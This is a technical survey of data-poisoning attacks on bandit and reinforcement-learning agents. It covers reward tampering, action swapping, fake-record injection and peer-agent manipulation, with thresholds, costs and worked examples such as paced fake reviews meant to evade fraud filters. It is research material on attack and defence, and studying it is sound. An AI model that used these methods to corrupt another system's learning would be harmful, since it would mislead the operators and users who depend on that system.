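|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only, unrestricted | 0.01 s | 0.04 s | 0.61 s |
| Rewards and transitions, restricted | 0.06 s | 0.22 s | 1.27 s |
| Transitions only, unrestricted | 3.09 s | 14.98 s | 126.97 s |
| Rewards and transitions, unrestricted | 8.35 s | 42.45 s | 273.20 s |

The attack that suits online learners is thus also quick to compute. But 100 states is tiny compared with practical reinforcement learning problems, and Rakhsha and colleagues leave large and continuous environments to future work.

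### Knowledge, rare states and stealth

All of this assumes that the attacker knows every reward and transition probability. The margin gives some protection against mistakes. Suppose the attacker believes that the workshop gives a reward of 0.8 per step instead of 1. It then subtracts 0.84 instead of the required 1, and the target policy still earns more than any other, but by 0.02 instead of 0.1. If the attacker believes that the reward is 0.7, it subtracts 0.76. Always heading for the workshop now earns 0.14 against the target's 0.1, so the attack fails, and the attacker keeps subtracting 0.76 in nearly every step. As with the constant attack on bandits, the attacker's total change to the rewards is largest when each change is slightly too small.

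The theory also requires every policy to keep visiting every state. If a neighbour never visits the state in which it deviates, it earns exactly what the target earns, and changing that state's rewards cannot create a margin. If it spends one step in a thousand there, a margin of 0.1 alone requires a reward reduction of 100. Random jumps limit this problem in the test environments, guaranteeing that every policy spends at least 2.5% of its steps in each state of the four-state chain. Many real tasks have no such jumps, and some end permanently when the agent reaches a goal or fails. An attacker could reasonably ignore states that the learner will hardly ever see, but the goal as Rakhsha and colleagues define it does not allow that. They suggest partly specified target policies as future work.

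Their claim that the attacks are stealthy is the weakest part of the case. They use a small norm as a proxy for being hard to detect, but never test an attack against a detector. The two-room example suggests that the proxy is poor. The only genuine rewards there are 0 and 1, but the restricted attack on rewards produces a reward of −1, and the attack with half the largest change produces rewards of 1.5 and −0.5. A simple range check would catch any of these the first time it appeared. An attack on transitions that cuts an action's success rate from 90% to below 10% would be obvious after a few attempts to anyone who knows what the action should do.

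A learner with no prior knowledge of the environment has nothing to compare these observations with. However, the restricted reward attack produces a recognisable pattern because it is optimal. It lowers each reward only as far as necessary, so every neighbour it pushes down ends up behind the target by exactly the same margin. Both of the robot's neighbours end up exactly 0.1 behind. This would be unlikely in a natural environment, so a defender can exploit it.

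## Adaptive and non-adaptive reward poisoning

In Rakhsha and colleagues' non-adaptive attack, the attacker designs an altered environment in advance and applies it regardless of how the learner responds. An adaptive attacker can instead fit each change to the learner's current estimates. In one small test by Zhang and colleagues, the learner took thousands of steps to adopt the target policy under a non-adaptive attack and about thirty under an adaptive one. The adaptive attack also made much larger changes to the rewards, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

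### What "adaptive" means

Papers on poisoning use the word in at least four ways.

- For Jun and colleagues, an adaptive attack is one that costs less when the problem is easier to attack. They call the constant attack non-adaptive.
- In the name of Liu and Shroff's attack ACE, "adaptive" refers to estimating the arms' unknown means as the rewards come in.
- *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2021) calls an attacker "fully adaptive" if it can respond to the learner's action in the current round. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) assumes the same order of moves, and Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, report a separation between this setting and the corruption model of earlier work.
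- Zhang and colleagues call an attack adaptive if the change depends on what the learner has learned so far. A non-adaptive attack looks only at the current state, the action and the next state.

From here on, an attack is "adaptive" if its changes to the rewards depend on what the learner has learned. The oracle attack is therefore non-adaptive. Jun and colleagues' attacks on epsilon-greedy and UCB are adaptive because they compute each change from the learner's recorded averages. ACE is a borderline case because its changes depend on the attacker's own averages rather than the learner's.

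Recent papers use similar definitions. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) calls an attacker adaptive if it uses the learner's past interactions. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), a paper on wireless networks, the adaptive attacker waits until the learner's estimated value passes a threshold, then flips the sign of the reward or shrinks it.

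### The attacker's task as a control problem

Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, describes attacks as control problems. In reward poisoning, the system being controlled is the learner and the input is the change to the reward. For a bandit, the state consists of each arm's pull count and recorded average, and the arm the learner has just chosen. In Zhu's example, the penalty for each round is the square of the change, plus a fixed λ if the chosen arm is not the target. The attacker looks for the rule that minimises the total penalty. *Online Data Poisoning Attack* (2019) treats poisoning of a data stream in the same way. Its two attacks, one based on planning and the other on reinforcement learning, did nearly as well as an attacker who knows the data distribution in advance.

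Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to Q-learning with epsilon-greedy exploration at a constant rate ε. With the attacker's change δ added to the reward, the learner's update is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·(r + δ + γ·max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)).

Here α is the learning rate, and δ may not exceed Δ in size. The white-box attacker bases δ on the current state, action, reward, next state and the whole Q-table. It tries to minimise the delay, which is the expected number of steps at which the table doesn't favour the target policy in at least one state the attacker cares about. Exploratory actions don't count as delay if the table still ranks the target actions first.

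An optimal adaptive attack is hard to compute because the control problem is large. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that an attacker can compute an optimal attack on a fixed policy in polynomial time if the rewards take finitely many values. The method extends to policies that depend on past events, but the problem then grows with the number of possible histories. With four states, two actions and two possible rewards, ten steps allow 16¹⁰ histories, or about a trillion. The Q-table condenses the history into one number for each state and action, but these numbers vary continuously, so exact planning is still infeasible and the attacker needs approximations or hand-designed rules.

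### How large the changes must be

Adding Δ to every reward raises every value by Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, which is Δ/(1 − γ), and subtracting Δ from every reward lowers every value by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues prove that no other sequence of changes of at most Δ each, adaptive or not, can move a value further in the long run.

The proof compares the learner with two imaginary ones that take the same actions in the same states. One always receives r + Δ and the other r − Δ. Raising a reward or an earlier estimate never lowers the updated estimate, so by induction the real learner's estimates always lie between those of the other two. Because the imaginary learners face fixed reward functions, their estimates converge if they keep trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable speed.

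In a given state, let the value gap be the amount by which the best action's true value Q* exceeds that of the best target action. The attacker can close it from both sides, by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ) in total. The attack must therefore fail if

Δ < (1 − γ)/2 · (largest value gap in any target state).

With γ = 0.9 and a value gap of 1, this threshold is 0.05. A similar formula gives a second threshold, using the smallest lead of a best action over the runner-up in any state. If Δ is below this second threshold, the learner still learns the best action in every state, so Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards that give the best actions a wide lead. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would widen the lead, but it helps only if the attacker's limit does not grow as well.

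To find a level at which an attack succeeds, Zhang and colleagues work backwards from the values they want the learner to have. In each target state, they raise the value of every target action by Δ/(1 + γ) and lower the value of every other action by the same amount. Values in other states stay as they are. The target comes out ahead if 2Δ/(1 + γ) exceeds the value gap, which means

Δ > (1 + γ)/2 · (largest value gap in any target state).

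For the same example, this is 0.95. Bellman's equation then gives the rewards that produce the new values Q′:

R′(s, a) = Q′(s, a) − γ · E[ max over a′ of Q′(s′, a′) ].

The attacker adds the difference between R′ and the true reward. The entry and the value of the next state have each moved by at most Δ/(1 + γ), so the reward changes by at most (1 + γ) · Δ/(1 + γ) = Δ. This attack is non-adaptive, so the altered rewards stay fixed and the learner's estimates converge to Q′. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026), Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues later derived this upper threshold from a more general test.

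### Between the thresholds

The upper threshold is 19 times the lower one when γ = 0.9, and neither theorem covers the range between them. The lower threshold is based on the assumption that every later reward can help the attacker, while the upper one allows for later values moving in the wrong direction.

The upper threshold is not always necessary. In a bandit with a value gap of 1, treated as a one-state MDP, the construction at the threshold adds 0.95 to the target arm's reward and subtracts 0.05 from the other arm's. Adding 0.5 to the target's reward and subtracting 0.5 from the other's closes the same gap. No fixed attack can close it with a smaller maximum change, because both actions lead back to the same state and any change in that state's value affects them equally. If the two actions led to separate regions that the learner seldom left, changes to all the later rewards would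 add up, and the required change per reward would be close to 0.05.

For non-adaptive attacks, the exact limit is the solution of an optimisation problem that Zhang and colleagues attribute to Huang and Zhu (2019). The five-state chain used by Zhang and colleagues is simple enough to solve by hand. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives 1. The target policy is to move right everywhere except in the leftmost state, where the learner should walk into the wall. In that state, moving right has a value of 0.385 and walking into the wall has a value of 0.247, a gap of about 0.139. The thresholds are 0.0069 and 0.132.

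The best fixed attack adds Δ each time the learner walks into the wall and subtracts Δ from each of the four steps to the goal. Walking into the wall forever is then worth 10·(Δ − 0.1), and heading for the goal is worth 0.385 − 3.44Δ. Walking into the wall is worth more when Δ is above about 0.103. No comparable calculation exists for adaptive attacks, so nobody knows how far below this threshold they could succeed.

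### Why a fixed attack can take so long

A strong enough non-adaptive attack will eventually succeed, but the learner has to visit each target state before it can learn anything there. In the chain, the learner starts next to the goal. The altered rewards soon teach it to move right in the middle states, as the target policy requires, so it can then reach the leftmost state only through a run of exploratory moves.

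With ε = 0.1 and two actions, the learner moves left by chance in 5% of steps and right in the other 95%. Getting one state further left for the first time takes 20 steps on average. Each further state takes 20 steps plus 19 times the wait for the one before, because the learner usually slips back and has to regain the lost state. The three moves to the wall therefore take 20 + 400 + 7,620 steps, or about 8,000. The wait grows exponentially with the number of states, so adding one more state to the chain would raise the total to about 153,000.

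This rough calculation agrees well with the experiment. Over 1,000 runs of 100,000 steps each, with Δ = 0.2, Zhang and colleagues measured an average delay of 9,430 steps for the constructed attack. Their theoretical bound is far looser and is proportional to the fifth power of the covering time, the time the learner needs to try every action in every state. Even a covering time of 8,000 steps would give a bound above 10¹⁹, ignoring constants.

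### The Fast Adaptive Attack

The Fast Adaptive Attack first trains the learner to reach a target state, rather than leaving this to chance.

The basic tool, which Zhang and colleagues call the greedy attack, is meant to make the learner prefer a certain action in the current state. If the learner takes that action, the attacker adds just enough reward to rank it first. If the learner takes a different action, the attacker subtracts just enough reward to rank that action below the desired one. A learner that never explores needs at most |A| − 1 visits to a state before it prefers the desired action, where |A| is the number of actions. With exploration, the expected number of visits is at most |A|/(1 − ε).

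The full attack works through the target states one at a time:

1. The attacker ranks the target states by their distance from the start, farthest first.
2. It computes the quickest route to the first state on the list and uses the greedy attack to teach the learner that route.
3. When the learner arrives, the attacker teaches it the target action for that state.
4. The attacker moves on to the next target state and teaches a new route, but it never undoes a target action the learner has already picked up.
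5. Once every target action is in place, the attacker uses the greedy attack only to keep them there.

The order matters because a target action can stop the learner from reaching other states. In the chain, the attacker first teaches the learner to go left all the way to the wall, and then works back towards the start. If the attacker began with the state next to the wall, the learner would always turn right there, and without exploration it would never reach the wall.

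Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected delay is at most

k·|S|·|A|·H/(1 − ε) + |A|/(1 − ε) · (|A|/ε)ᵏ · D.

Here k is the number of target states, |S| the number of states and H the maximum length of an episode. D is the largest expected number of steps between any two states when the learner takes the quickest route but still explores. The factor (|A|/ε)ᵏ accounts for target actions that block later routes, which the learner can get past only by exploring. In a grid world, D is at most of order |S|². The bound is then polynomial in |S|, but only if k grows no faster than log |S|, so the guarantee suits an attacker who targets a few states in a large environment.

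The other drawback is the size of the changes. The theorem requires Δ to be large enough that the limit never restricts the greedy attack. In the chain, this takes Δ = 1, which equals the reward at the goal and is more than seven times the level at which the non-adaptive attack is guaranteed to work.

The required change to the reward also depends heavily on the learning rate, because the greedy attack divides by α. Suppose the attacker needs to lower an entry by 0.6 more than the ordinary update would. It subtracts 0.67 from the reward when α = 0.9, the rate in all the Q-learning experiments, but would have to subtract 60 when α = 0.01. The same is true of attacks on bandits, since a learner that keeps averages in effect uses a learning rate of 1/N after N pulls. An attacker who starts after the learner has gathered a lot of data would therefore need much larger changes to the reward than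 these experiments suggest.

### Attacks found by reinforcement learning

The Fast Adaptive Attack is designed to make a proof possible, and better attacks may exist. Zhang and colleagues searched for them by training an attacker with TD3, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. The attacker's observation includes the learner's Q-table, and its action is the change to the reward. A delay count gives the attacker little guidance, because every step adds the same penalty until the learner prefers the last target action. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a smoother loss that adds up how far the Q-values of the target actions trail those of other actions in each target state.

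| Test | Non-adaptive | Fast Adaptive Attack | Fast Adaptive Attack refined by TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-state chain, average delay | 9,430 steps (Δ = 0.2) | 30 steps (Δ = 1) | 13 steps (Δ = 1) |
| Chains of 3 to 12 states, Δ = 2 | roughly exponential growth (best attack found by TD3) | linear growth | linear growth |
| 10 × 10 grid, second target policy | not compared | about 1,000 steps | about 500 steps |

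The Fast Adaptive Attack probably wastes some of the thirty steps. It teaches the learner to walk into the wall before it teaches the middle states, and a learner that prefers the wall leaves it in only 5% of steps, so the average wait is 20 steps if the episode doesn't end first. A cleverer attacker could wait until the learner steps away from the wall and punish that step, which would rank the wall first just as the learner leaves.

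An attacker trained from scratch with TD3 never achieved all the target actions in two chains and two versions of the grid. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because random exploration seldom reached the rarer target states. Training succeeded when TD3 only had to learn corrections to the Fast Adaptive Attack.

The two grid tests show when such corrections help. In both, the target actions form a path through the grid, so a learner that enters at the beginning follows it from one target state to the next. The Fast Adaptive Attack always starts with the farthest state. For one target policy, that state was at the beginning of the path, and TD3 could hardly improve on the attack. For the other, that state was in the middle, and the refined attack took about half as long.

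Zhang and colleagues also attacked a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network instead of a table. The learner had already mastered the cartpole task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and the attacker wanted it to perform as badly as possible. The trained attacker ruined its performance much faster than a simple one that subtracted 1.1 from every reward, which changed the true reward of 1 per step to −0.1. To keep the attacker's observation small, they froze all but the last layer of the network, so the learner was much simpler than an ordinary deep Q-network.

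### How much of the advantage comes from adapting

The figures of 9,430 and 30 steps come from attacks with different limits, Δ = 0.2 and Δ = 1 respectively. Zhang and colleagues also compared attacks under the same limit. At Δ = 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than non-adaptive ones. Raising Δ to 1 made adaptive attacks very fast but helped the best non-adaptive ones only a little. Adapting to the learner therefore helps only when the attacker can also make large changes.

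They call all the attacks feasible at 0.1 because the delay was well below the 100,000 steps of each run. But 0.1 is just under the 0.103 limit calculated above for fixed attacks on this chain, so any success of the non-adaptive attacks there should be temporary.

The theory favors adaptive attacks less strongly than the experiments do. Zhang and colleagues write that non-adaptive attacks require exponentially many steps, but they prove only an upper bound for one such attack and give an example in which the covering time is exponential. They don't prove that every non-adaptive attack is slow. The chain also has a target action in every state before the goal, so the polynomial guarantee for the Fast Adaptive Attack doesn't apply to it. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, the bound for the adaptive attack grows by a factor of 20 for each target state, while the wait under the fixed attack grows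 by a factor of about 19 for each state. For the five-state chain, the adaptive bound is more than a million steps. The theorem therefore doesn't account for the linear growth in the experiments, which is much better than the bound.

A better non-adaptive attack may also exist. The learner in these experiments starts with every value at zero. If every reward is negative, the actions it has tried look worse than the untried ones, so it tries new ones without waiting for random exploration. An attacker might be able to choose fixed penalties that drive the learner to the wall this way and still leave the target policy best. TD3 did not find such an attack, but it also failed to find good adaptive attacks without help.

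In tabular Q-learning, access to the learner's Q-table adds little to what the attacker already knows. The update is deterministic, so an attacker who is present from the first step and knows the initial table, the learning rate and the discount factor can recompute the whole table from the rewards and transitions it observes. Against a deep Q-network that trains on random samples of past experience, the attacker would also need to know the random choices, or have direct access to the network.

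The trained attacker's 13 steps also exclude its training. Zhang and colleagues trained it with TD3 for 5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, or five million steps, against simulated copies of the learner. This is feasible for an attacker with a perfect simulator, but not for one that has to practise on the real learner.

The measure of delay is also questionable because it counts the learner as off target until its table is right in every target state, including states it almost never visits. A learner that starts next to the goal and moves right will reach the wall about once in 8,000 steps. If success meant taking the target action in nearly every step, the learner in the chain would come close to succeeding without any attack. The stricter measure makes sense if the attacker expects someone to place the learner at the wall after training. Otherwise, much of the exponential delay is spent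 waiting for a change in behaviour that rarely appears.

Even an attacker who can read the table and set any reward may face an exponential wait. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, prove this for a helpful teacher, whose task is mathematically the same. Their worst case is an environment shaped like a peacock, with a long neck of states leading to a fan of target states. Any wrong move along the neck sends the learner to a dead end for the rest of the episode. In such environments, the expected number of steps is at least of order

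(|S| − D)·|A|·H · (1 / (p·(1 − ε)))ᴰ,

where D is now the smallest number of moves needed to reach the most remote state, and p is the smallest non-zero transition probability. With ε = 0.1 and moves that always work, the last factor is about 3 for a neck of ten states. If each move works only half the time, it is about 2,900.

The same paper gives a teaching method that nearly matches this bound in every environment. It orders the states so that an action the learner has already been taught never blocks a later route. The exponent therefore does not depend on the number of target states, which improves on the guarantee for the Fast Adaptive Attack. However, finding the shortest lesson for a given environment is NP-hard, and the analysis assumes that one reward can always move an action to the top or bottom of the ranking. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues leave open what happens when rewards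 must lie between 0 and 1.

The learner's way of exploring also contributes to the wait. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows that if rewards are unbounded, an attacker can steer any learner with order-optimal regret to any target policy by changing rewards by a total of order √T. Such learners usually seek out states they know little about, whereas epsilon-greedy relies on lucky runs of random moves to reach them. An attacker would therefore have less need to lead a learner that explores deliberately to those states.

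## Bounded rewards, fake interactions and changed actions

Lowering the other arms' rewards works less well when rewards are clicks or star ratings. An attacker who has to report valid rewards cannot push another arm's average below the lowest possible reward, so the target arm's lead is at most the difference between its own mean and that minimum.

### A target that hardly anyone clicks

Suppose a news site has two articles, and 60% of visitors click on the first. The target is the second article, and the attacker erases every click on the first, as in the attack on bandits by Rangi and colleagues that replaces rewards with zero. The first article now appears to have a click rate of zero. UCB with σ = 1/2 returns to it whenever its bonus, 1.5√(log t / N), exceeds the target's index. Ignoring noise in the averages, this gives:

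| Target's click rate | Pulls of the first article in 1 million / 10 million rounds | Clicks erased in 1 million / 10 million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 122 / 144 | 73 / 86 |
| 10% | 2,800 / 3,500 | 1,700 / 2,100 |
| 2% | 47,000 / 76,000 | 28,000 / 45,000 |
| 0% | 500,000 / 5 million | 300,000 / 3 million |

If the target article has a 2% click rate, the attacker has to erase nearly 400 times as many clicks over a million rounds as with a 50% click rate. If nobody clicks the target, the two articles look identical to the learner, so it divides its pulls between them forever and the attack fails.

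Zeng and colleagues encountered this limit using film ratings from the MovieLens dataset. They counted four stars or more as a reward of 1 and anything less as 0. Their target was the film *Glitter*, with a mean reward of 11/669, or 1.6%, and the other options were nine popular films. When the attacker lowered the other films' rewards only as far as the scale allowed, UCB still chose those films in nearly half of the 1,000,000 rounds. The calculation behind the table gives about 48%.

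When Zeng and colleagues instead used their attack with fake records, which also raises the target's average reward, UCB chose *Glitter* in every round after the learner started. For the two articles and a target that nobody clicks, their leading-order formula gives about 59,000 fake records for a million rounds, 40,000 of them false clicks on the target, compared with 73 erased clicks.

To erase clicks, an attacker needs access to the site's logging system, for example through a compromised component that can drop events. Adding records before launch only requires getting fake interactions into the data the site uses to initialise the learner.

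### A counterexample in reinforcement learning

In an MDP, the lower bound on rewards can block an attack even when the target's rewards are well above it, because a non-target action may lead to a better state. Rangi and colleagues prove this for episodic reinforcement learning, where the learner plays T episodes of H steps each. Their attacker can change the learner's action before it reaches the environment, the reward before it reaches the learner, or both, but only when the learner departs from the target policy. Without this restriction, the attacker could end up making changes in nearly every episode.

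The counterexample has two states, two actions and two steps per episode. The rewards are:

| | Stay | Move to the other state |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| State 2 | 0.6 | 1 |

The target policy is to stay in both states. All rewards, true or false, must lie between 0 and 1.

1. A learner that starts in state 1 and follows the target policy stays twice and collects 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.
2. It could instead move to state 2 and then stay there. The attacker can lower the reward for moving from 1 to 0, but no further.
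3. Staying in state 2 is what the target policy prescribes, so the attacker has to leave that reward of 0.6 alone.
4. The detour therefore earns at least 0.6, and the target policy cannot be the best one.

To succeed, the attacker would have to report a reward below −0.1 for the move. Knowing the whole environment does not help.

Changing only actions also fails in the same environment, but by a smaller margin. When the learner tries to move out of state 1, the attacker can allow the move or make the learner stay. If it moves, the learner collects 1 + 0.6. If it stays, it collects 0.25 + 0.25, which is exactly what the target policy earns. With only two actions available, the attacker can make moving look as bad as staying, but no worse.

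The attacker can succeed by combining the two changes. Whenever the learner departs from the target policy, the attacker substitutes the target action and reports a reward of zero. If the learner tries to move out of state 1, it now stays there and receives no reward for that step, so it collects 0 + 0.25 instead of 0.5. In general, each departure takes the learner to the same next state as the target action would, but without that action's reward. A learner whose regret is of order √T, ignoring logarithms and the length of an episode, can therefore depart only about √T/μ_min times, where μ_min is the smallest mean reward of any target action. The total reward change and the number of substituted actions both have this order, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the environment beyond the target policy.

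Rangi and colleagues also show that no attack can succeed against every such learner with total corruption of lower order than √T. Their evidence is an existing robust algorithm, BARBAR-RL, whose regret stays sublinear at that level of corruption. They assume that all mean rewards are above zero and describe this as a way to avoid technicalities about ties. But the cost bound divides by μ_min, so a target action that earns almost nothing hinders the attack here as much as the unpopular article does in a bandit.

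The √T attack on learners with unbounded rewards changes only rewards. The attacker does not know where each action leads, so it allows for the worst case, in which the highest possible rewards follow a non-target action and the lowest follow the target action. Once its estimates are accurate, it reports a reward just below −0.5 for the first move out of state 1. Any reward below −0.1 would be enough, but the larger reduction lets the attacker avoid learning the transitions.

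The counterexample shows that no attack can work for every environment and target with only small total changes to the rewards, but such attacks remain possible in many individual environments. In the counterexample, an attacker who was allowed to change the target's rewards could make the target policy best by raising the reward for staying in state 1 from 0.25 to just over 0.3 and reporting zero for every move. The changes would total about 0.1 for every episode that starts in state 1, or 100,000 over a million such episodes. The definition of success also covers states that the learner may never face. If every episode started in state 2, staying would earn 1.2 and moving only 0.25 once the attacker had set the rewards for moving to zero. Reward changes alone would then keep the learner on the target policy's path.

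Rangi and colleagues give the example of drones that learn where to patrol against poachers, who might falsify the drones' reports and alter their movements. The combined attack requires control of the communication link in both directions, which would be hard for a poacher to get.

### Swapping the arm the learner pulls

An attacker who can change only the action often succeeds against a bandit learner. In *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, Liu and Lai (2020) consider an attacker who intercepts the learner's choice before it is carried out. The learner chooses article A, the attacker makes the site show article B, and the learner records the visitor's genuine reaction to B as a result for A. The attack cost is the number of rounds in which the attacker swaps the article.

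An attacker who knows which arm is worst can replace every pull of a non-target arm with a pull of the worst one. All the non-target arms then look equally bad, and the target looks best as long as it is better than the worst arm. If the target in the earlier bandit (means of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, σ = 0.1) is instead the arm with mean 0.6, the best arm appears to have a mean of 0.5, and UCB chooses it about 124 times in a million rounds. The attacker needs to swap only those pulls, since the third arm is already the worst.

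The number of swaps depends on the margin of 0.1 between the target and the worst arm, not on the gap of 0.3 between the best arm and the target. The attacker cannot widen the 0.1 margin.

An attacker who doesn't know the means has to find the worst arm during the attack. Liu and Lai's method is UCB in reverse. The attacker keeps its own average for each arm, based on the arm that actually produced each reward, and substitutes the arm with the smallest value of

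μ̂ᵢ − β(Nᵢ),

where β is the same allowance for error as in ACE and Nᵢ counts the rewards the arm has actually produced. A rarely used arm has a large allowance, so the attacker tries it. An arm whose mean is Δ above the worst can serve as the substitute only about (8σ²/Δ²)·log(π²Kt²/3δ) times before the attacker rules it out. Against UCB, the total number of swaps is of order log T.

In simulations with ten arms, means from 0.1 to 1.0 and σ = 0.1, the target arm had the second-lowest mean, 0.2. UCB pulled it in almost all of ten million rounds, and the number of swaps grew logarithmically. For these settings, Liu and Lai's theorem guarantees with probability 0.9 that the attacker makes at most about 27,000 swaps, or 0.3% of the rounds.

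If the target is the worst arm, the attacker cannot make another arm look worse than the target by swapping in a different arm. Liu and Lai prove that an attacker who makes only O(log T) swaps cannot then hold UCB's pulls of the other arms below order T^α, for any α below 9/(64K). This bound is weak, because for two arms α is at most 0.07, and T^0.07 does not overtake log T until T reaches about 10²⁵. The theorem also doesn't rule out success in the usual sense, because the target could still receive T − T^0.07 pulls, which is T − o(T). The real obstacle is probably much greater. If noise is ignored, the attacker can at best use so few swaps to make all the arms look equal, and UCB then divides its pulls evenly.

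This attacker resembles malware on an ad server that shows visitors a different ad from the one the learner chose. It has to control which ad is delivered but not the click data. Liu and Lai consider this attack harder to carry out than reward poisoning because the attacker can't set the reward directly. But every reward is genuine, so a check for impossible values wouldn't detect the attack, though a record of the ads visitors saw would.

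Liu and Lai extended the idea to episodic MDPs in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They give a white-box attack, the α-portion attack, that works on any efficient learner, and a black-box attack, LCB-H, that nearly matches it. Both attacks restrict the choice of target policy. If a target violates the restriction, the attack may fail, or the number of actions it changes may grow linearly. Some restriction is necessary because, in the counterexample above, no change of action could make staying better than moving.

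The theory also assumes a limit on the learner's expected dynamic regret, which compares the learner with a best policy that may change from one episode to the next. This is a stronger assumption than ordinary low regret. The proofs cover only environments whose states and actions fit in a table. A robot whose motor commands pass through a compromised controller would fit the model, as long as the learner doesn't check which command the motors carried out.

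### Adding fake interactions

Most outsiders cannot edit a site's data or change what it displays, but they can open accounts. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) models an attacker who leaves genuine interactions unchanged and adds fake ones while the learner is running. Each fake record consists of an arm and a reward within the valid range. The attacker can choose any arm, not just the one the learner last pulled, and the learner treats the record like any other.

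Zeng and colleagues measure the size of an attack by the number of fake records and by the sum of the distances between each fake reward and its arm's true mean. An attack succeeds only if both are o(T), and only genuine pulls of the target arm count toward success.

Their basic attack on UCB waits until the learner has pulled a non-target arm log T/δ₀² times, where δ₀ is a number the attacker chooses. It then adds enough records with the lowest possible reward to bring the arm's average down to

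μ̂_target − 2β(N_target) − 3σδ₀.

By then the arm has enough records to keep its bonus below 3σδ₀ until round T, so with high probability the learner never returns to it.

With the two articles at click rates of 60% and 50%, a million rounds, σ = 1/2 and δ₀ = 0.2, the attacker waits for 346 pulls of the first article. If we ignore the allowance 2β, it must then lower the article's average from 0.6 to 0.2, which takes 692 fake visits without a click. The learner counts these visits as real pulls, so the article's count rises to 1,038 and its exploration bonus shrinks. Editing rewards would change only the average.

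The lower bound on rewards also limits the attack. If the target's click rate were 31%, the attacker would have to lower the first article's average to 0.01, which would take about 20,000 fake visits. A smaller δ₀ lets the attacker target less popular articles but lengthens the wait. For a target with a click rate of 2%, the attacker would have to wait for at least 78,000 pulls of the first article.

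The theorem behind the attack gives an attack cost of order log T, but it assumes that the target's mean exceeds the lowest reward by at least 3β(1) + 3σδ₀. With ten arms, σ = 1/2, δ₀ = 0.2 and a failure probability of 0.05, the required gap is about 5.7. Clicks range from 0 to 1, so no target can satisfy the assumption. Zeng and colleagues point out that the attacker can instead use a weaker condition based on the sampling error at the moment of injection, and their experiments with binary ratings depend on it.

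A sudden flood of bad reviews might trigger a fraud filter, so a second version of the attack adds at most f records per arm at a time and pauses between batches. The attacker calculates the pause so that the learner does not pull the arm again before the next batch. The total attack cost has the same order as before. But the pause is the longest allowed under the analysis, so the guarantee would no longer hold if a platform forced fake accounts to wait longer.

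Zeng and colleagues tested both versions on UCB with ten MovieLens films, using the least popular film as the target and batches of up to ten records. Over a million rounds, counting genuine and fake records together, the learner chose the target 99.68% of the time. The remaining 3,200 or so rounds are close to the 3,114 that the waiting period implies, with 346 pulls of each of the nine other films. When the researchers added the same fake records at random times, the target's share fell to 0.02%, because by a randomly chosen round the learner has usually collected far more genuine ratings, which dilute the fake ones.

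An average of 17.65 fake records was enough to make Thompson sampling choose the target arm 99.99% of the time on synthetic rewards with very little noise (σ = 0.05). An attacker who could use rewards outside the valid range needed nine fake records, one for each of the other arms.

The closest real cases are fake restaurant reviews and click fraud. The attacker needs accounts that the platform accepts and must know the learner's algorithm, the noise level, the number of rounds, and the current average and count for each arm. Review sites publish averages and counts, though not necessarily the ones their algorithms use.

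The assumption that genuine feedback arrives only for the arm the learner has just chosen is a bigger departure from reality. Diners also review restaurants that no app recommended to them. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that if such reviews keep arriving at a steady rate, they dilute the fake ones, and the number of fake records needed may grow in proportion to T. The attacker would then be no better off than the seller who pays for praise of its own product.

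### Acting through another agent

An attacker may not need to alter the learner's data or commands if it controls another part of the learner's environment. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies an attacker who controls a peer, a second agent in the learner's training environment. The peer's actions affect the learner's results, so the attacker chooses the peer's policy to make the target policy the learner's best response.

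For example, the learner and its peer might be warehouse robots. The learner can take the north or the south aisle, and the attacker wants it to take the south one. If the peer stays out of the way, the learner's reward is 0.8 in the north aisle and 0.4 in the south. If the peer parks near the north aisle, the rewards become 0.5 in the north and 0.6 in the south, so the learner prefers the south and the attack succeeds. But if parking there also slowed traffic in the south aisle and cut its reward to 0.45, the north aisle would have the higher reward under either of the peer's actions or any mixture of them. The attack would then fail because the peer's behaviour changes both rewards, whereas a reward poisoner could lower the north aisle's reward alone.

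The attack is therefore not always feasible, and the paper shows that deciding whether it is feasible is computationally hard. With more than two agents, the attacker would also have to work out how they all respond to one another, although it might be able to exploit their conflicting goals.

This attacker is worth taking seriously because it needs no privileged access. A driver among self-driving cars that are still learning, or a trader in a market where other firms' algorithms learn from prices, has a legitimate place in the environment and acts only in ways open to any participant. The attacker does need both a peer with enough influence over the learner's rewards and a good model of how the learner will respond.

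## Attackers who know neither the environment nor the learner

Most attacks studied before *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* required the attacker to know the environment, the algorithm or both. The paper suggests that earlier research may therefore have overstated the threat, and gives the example of a seller who posts fake reviews to raise a product's ranking on a shopping site. Such a seller usually knows little about the market and even less about the ranking algorithm. Experiments on deep reinforcement learning suggest that attackers can often succeed without knowing the environment or the algorithm, but only by making large changes to the rewards.

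### Why ignorance costs more when there are several states

Liu and Shroff's ACE attack on bandits estimates each arm's mean from the true rewards that the attacker sees. If the learner rarely pulls an arm, the attacker's estimate for it is poor, but the attacker also rarely has to use that estimate.

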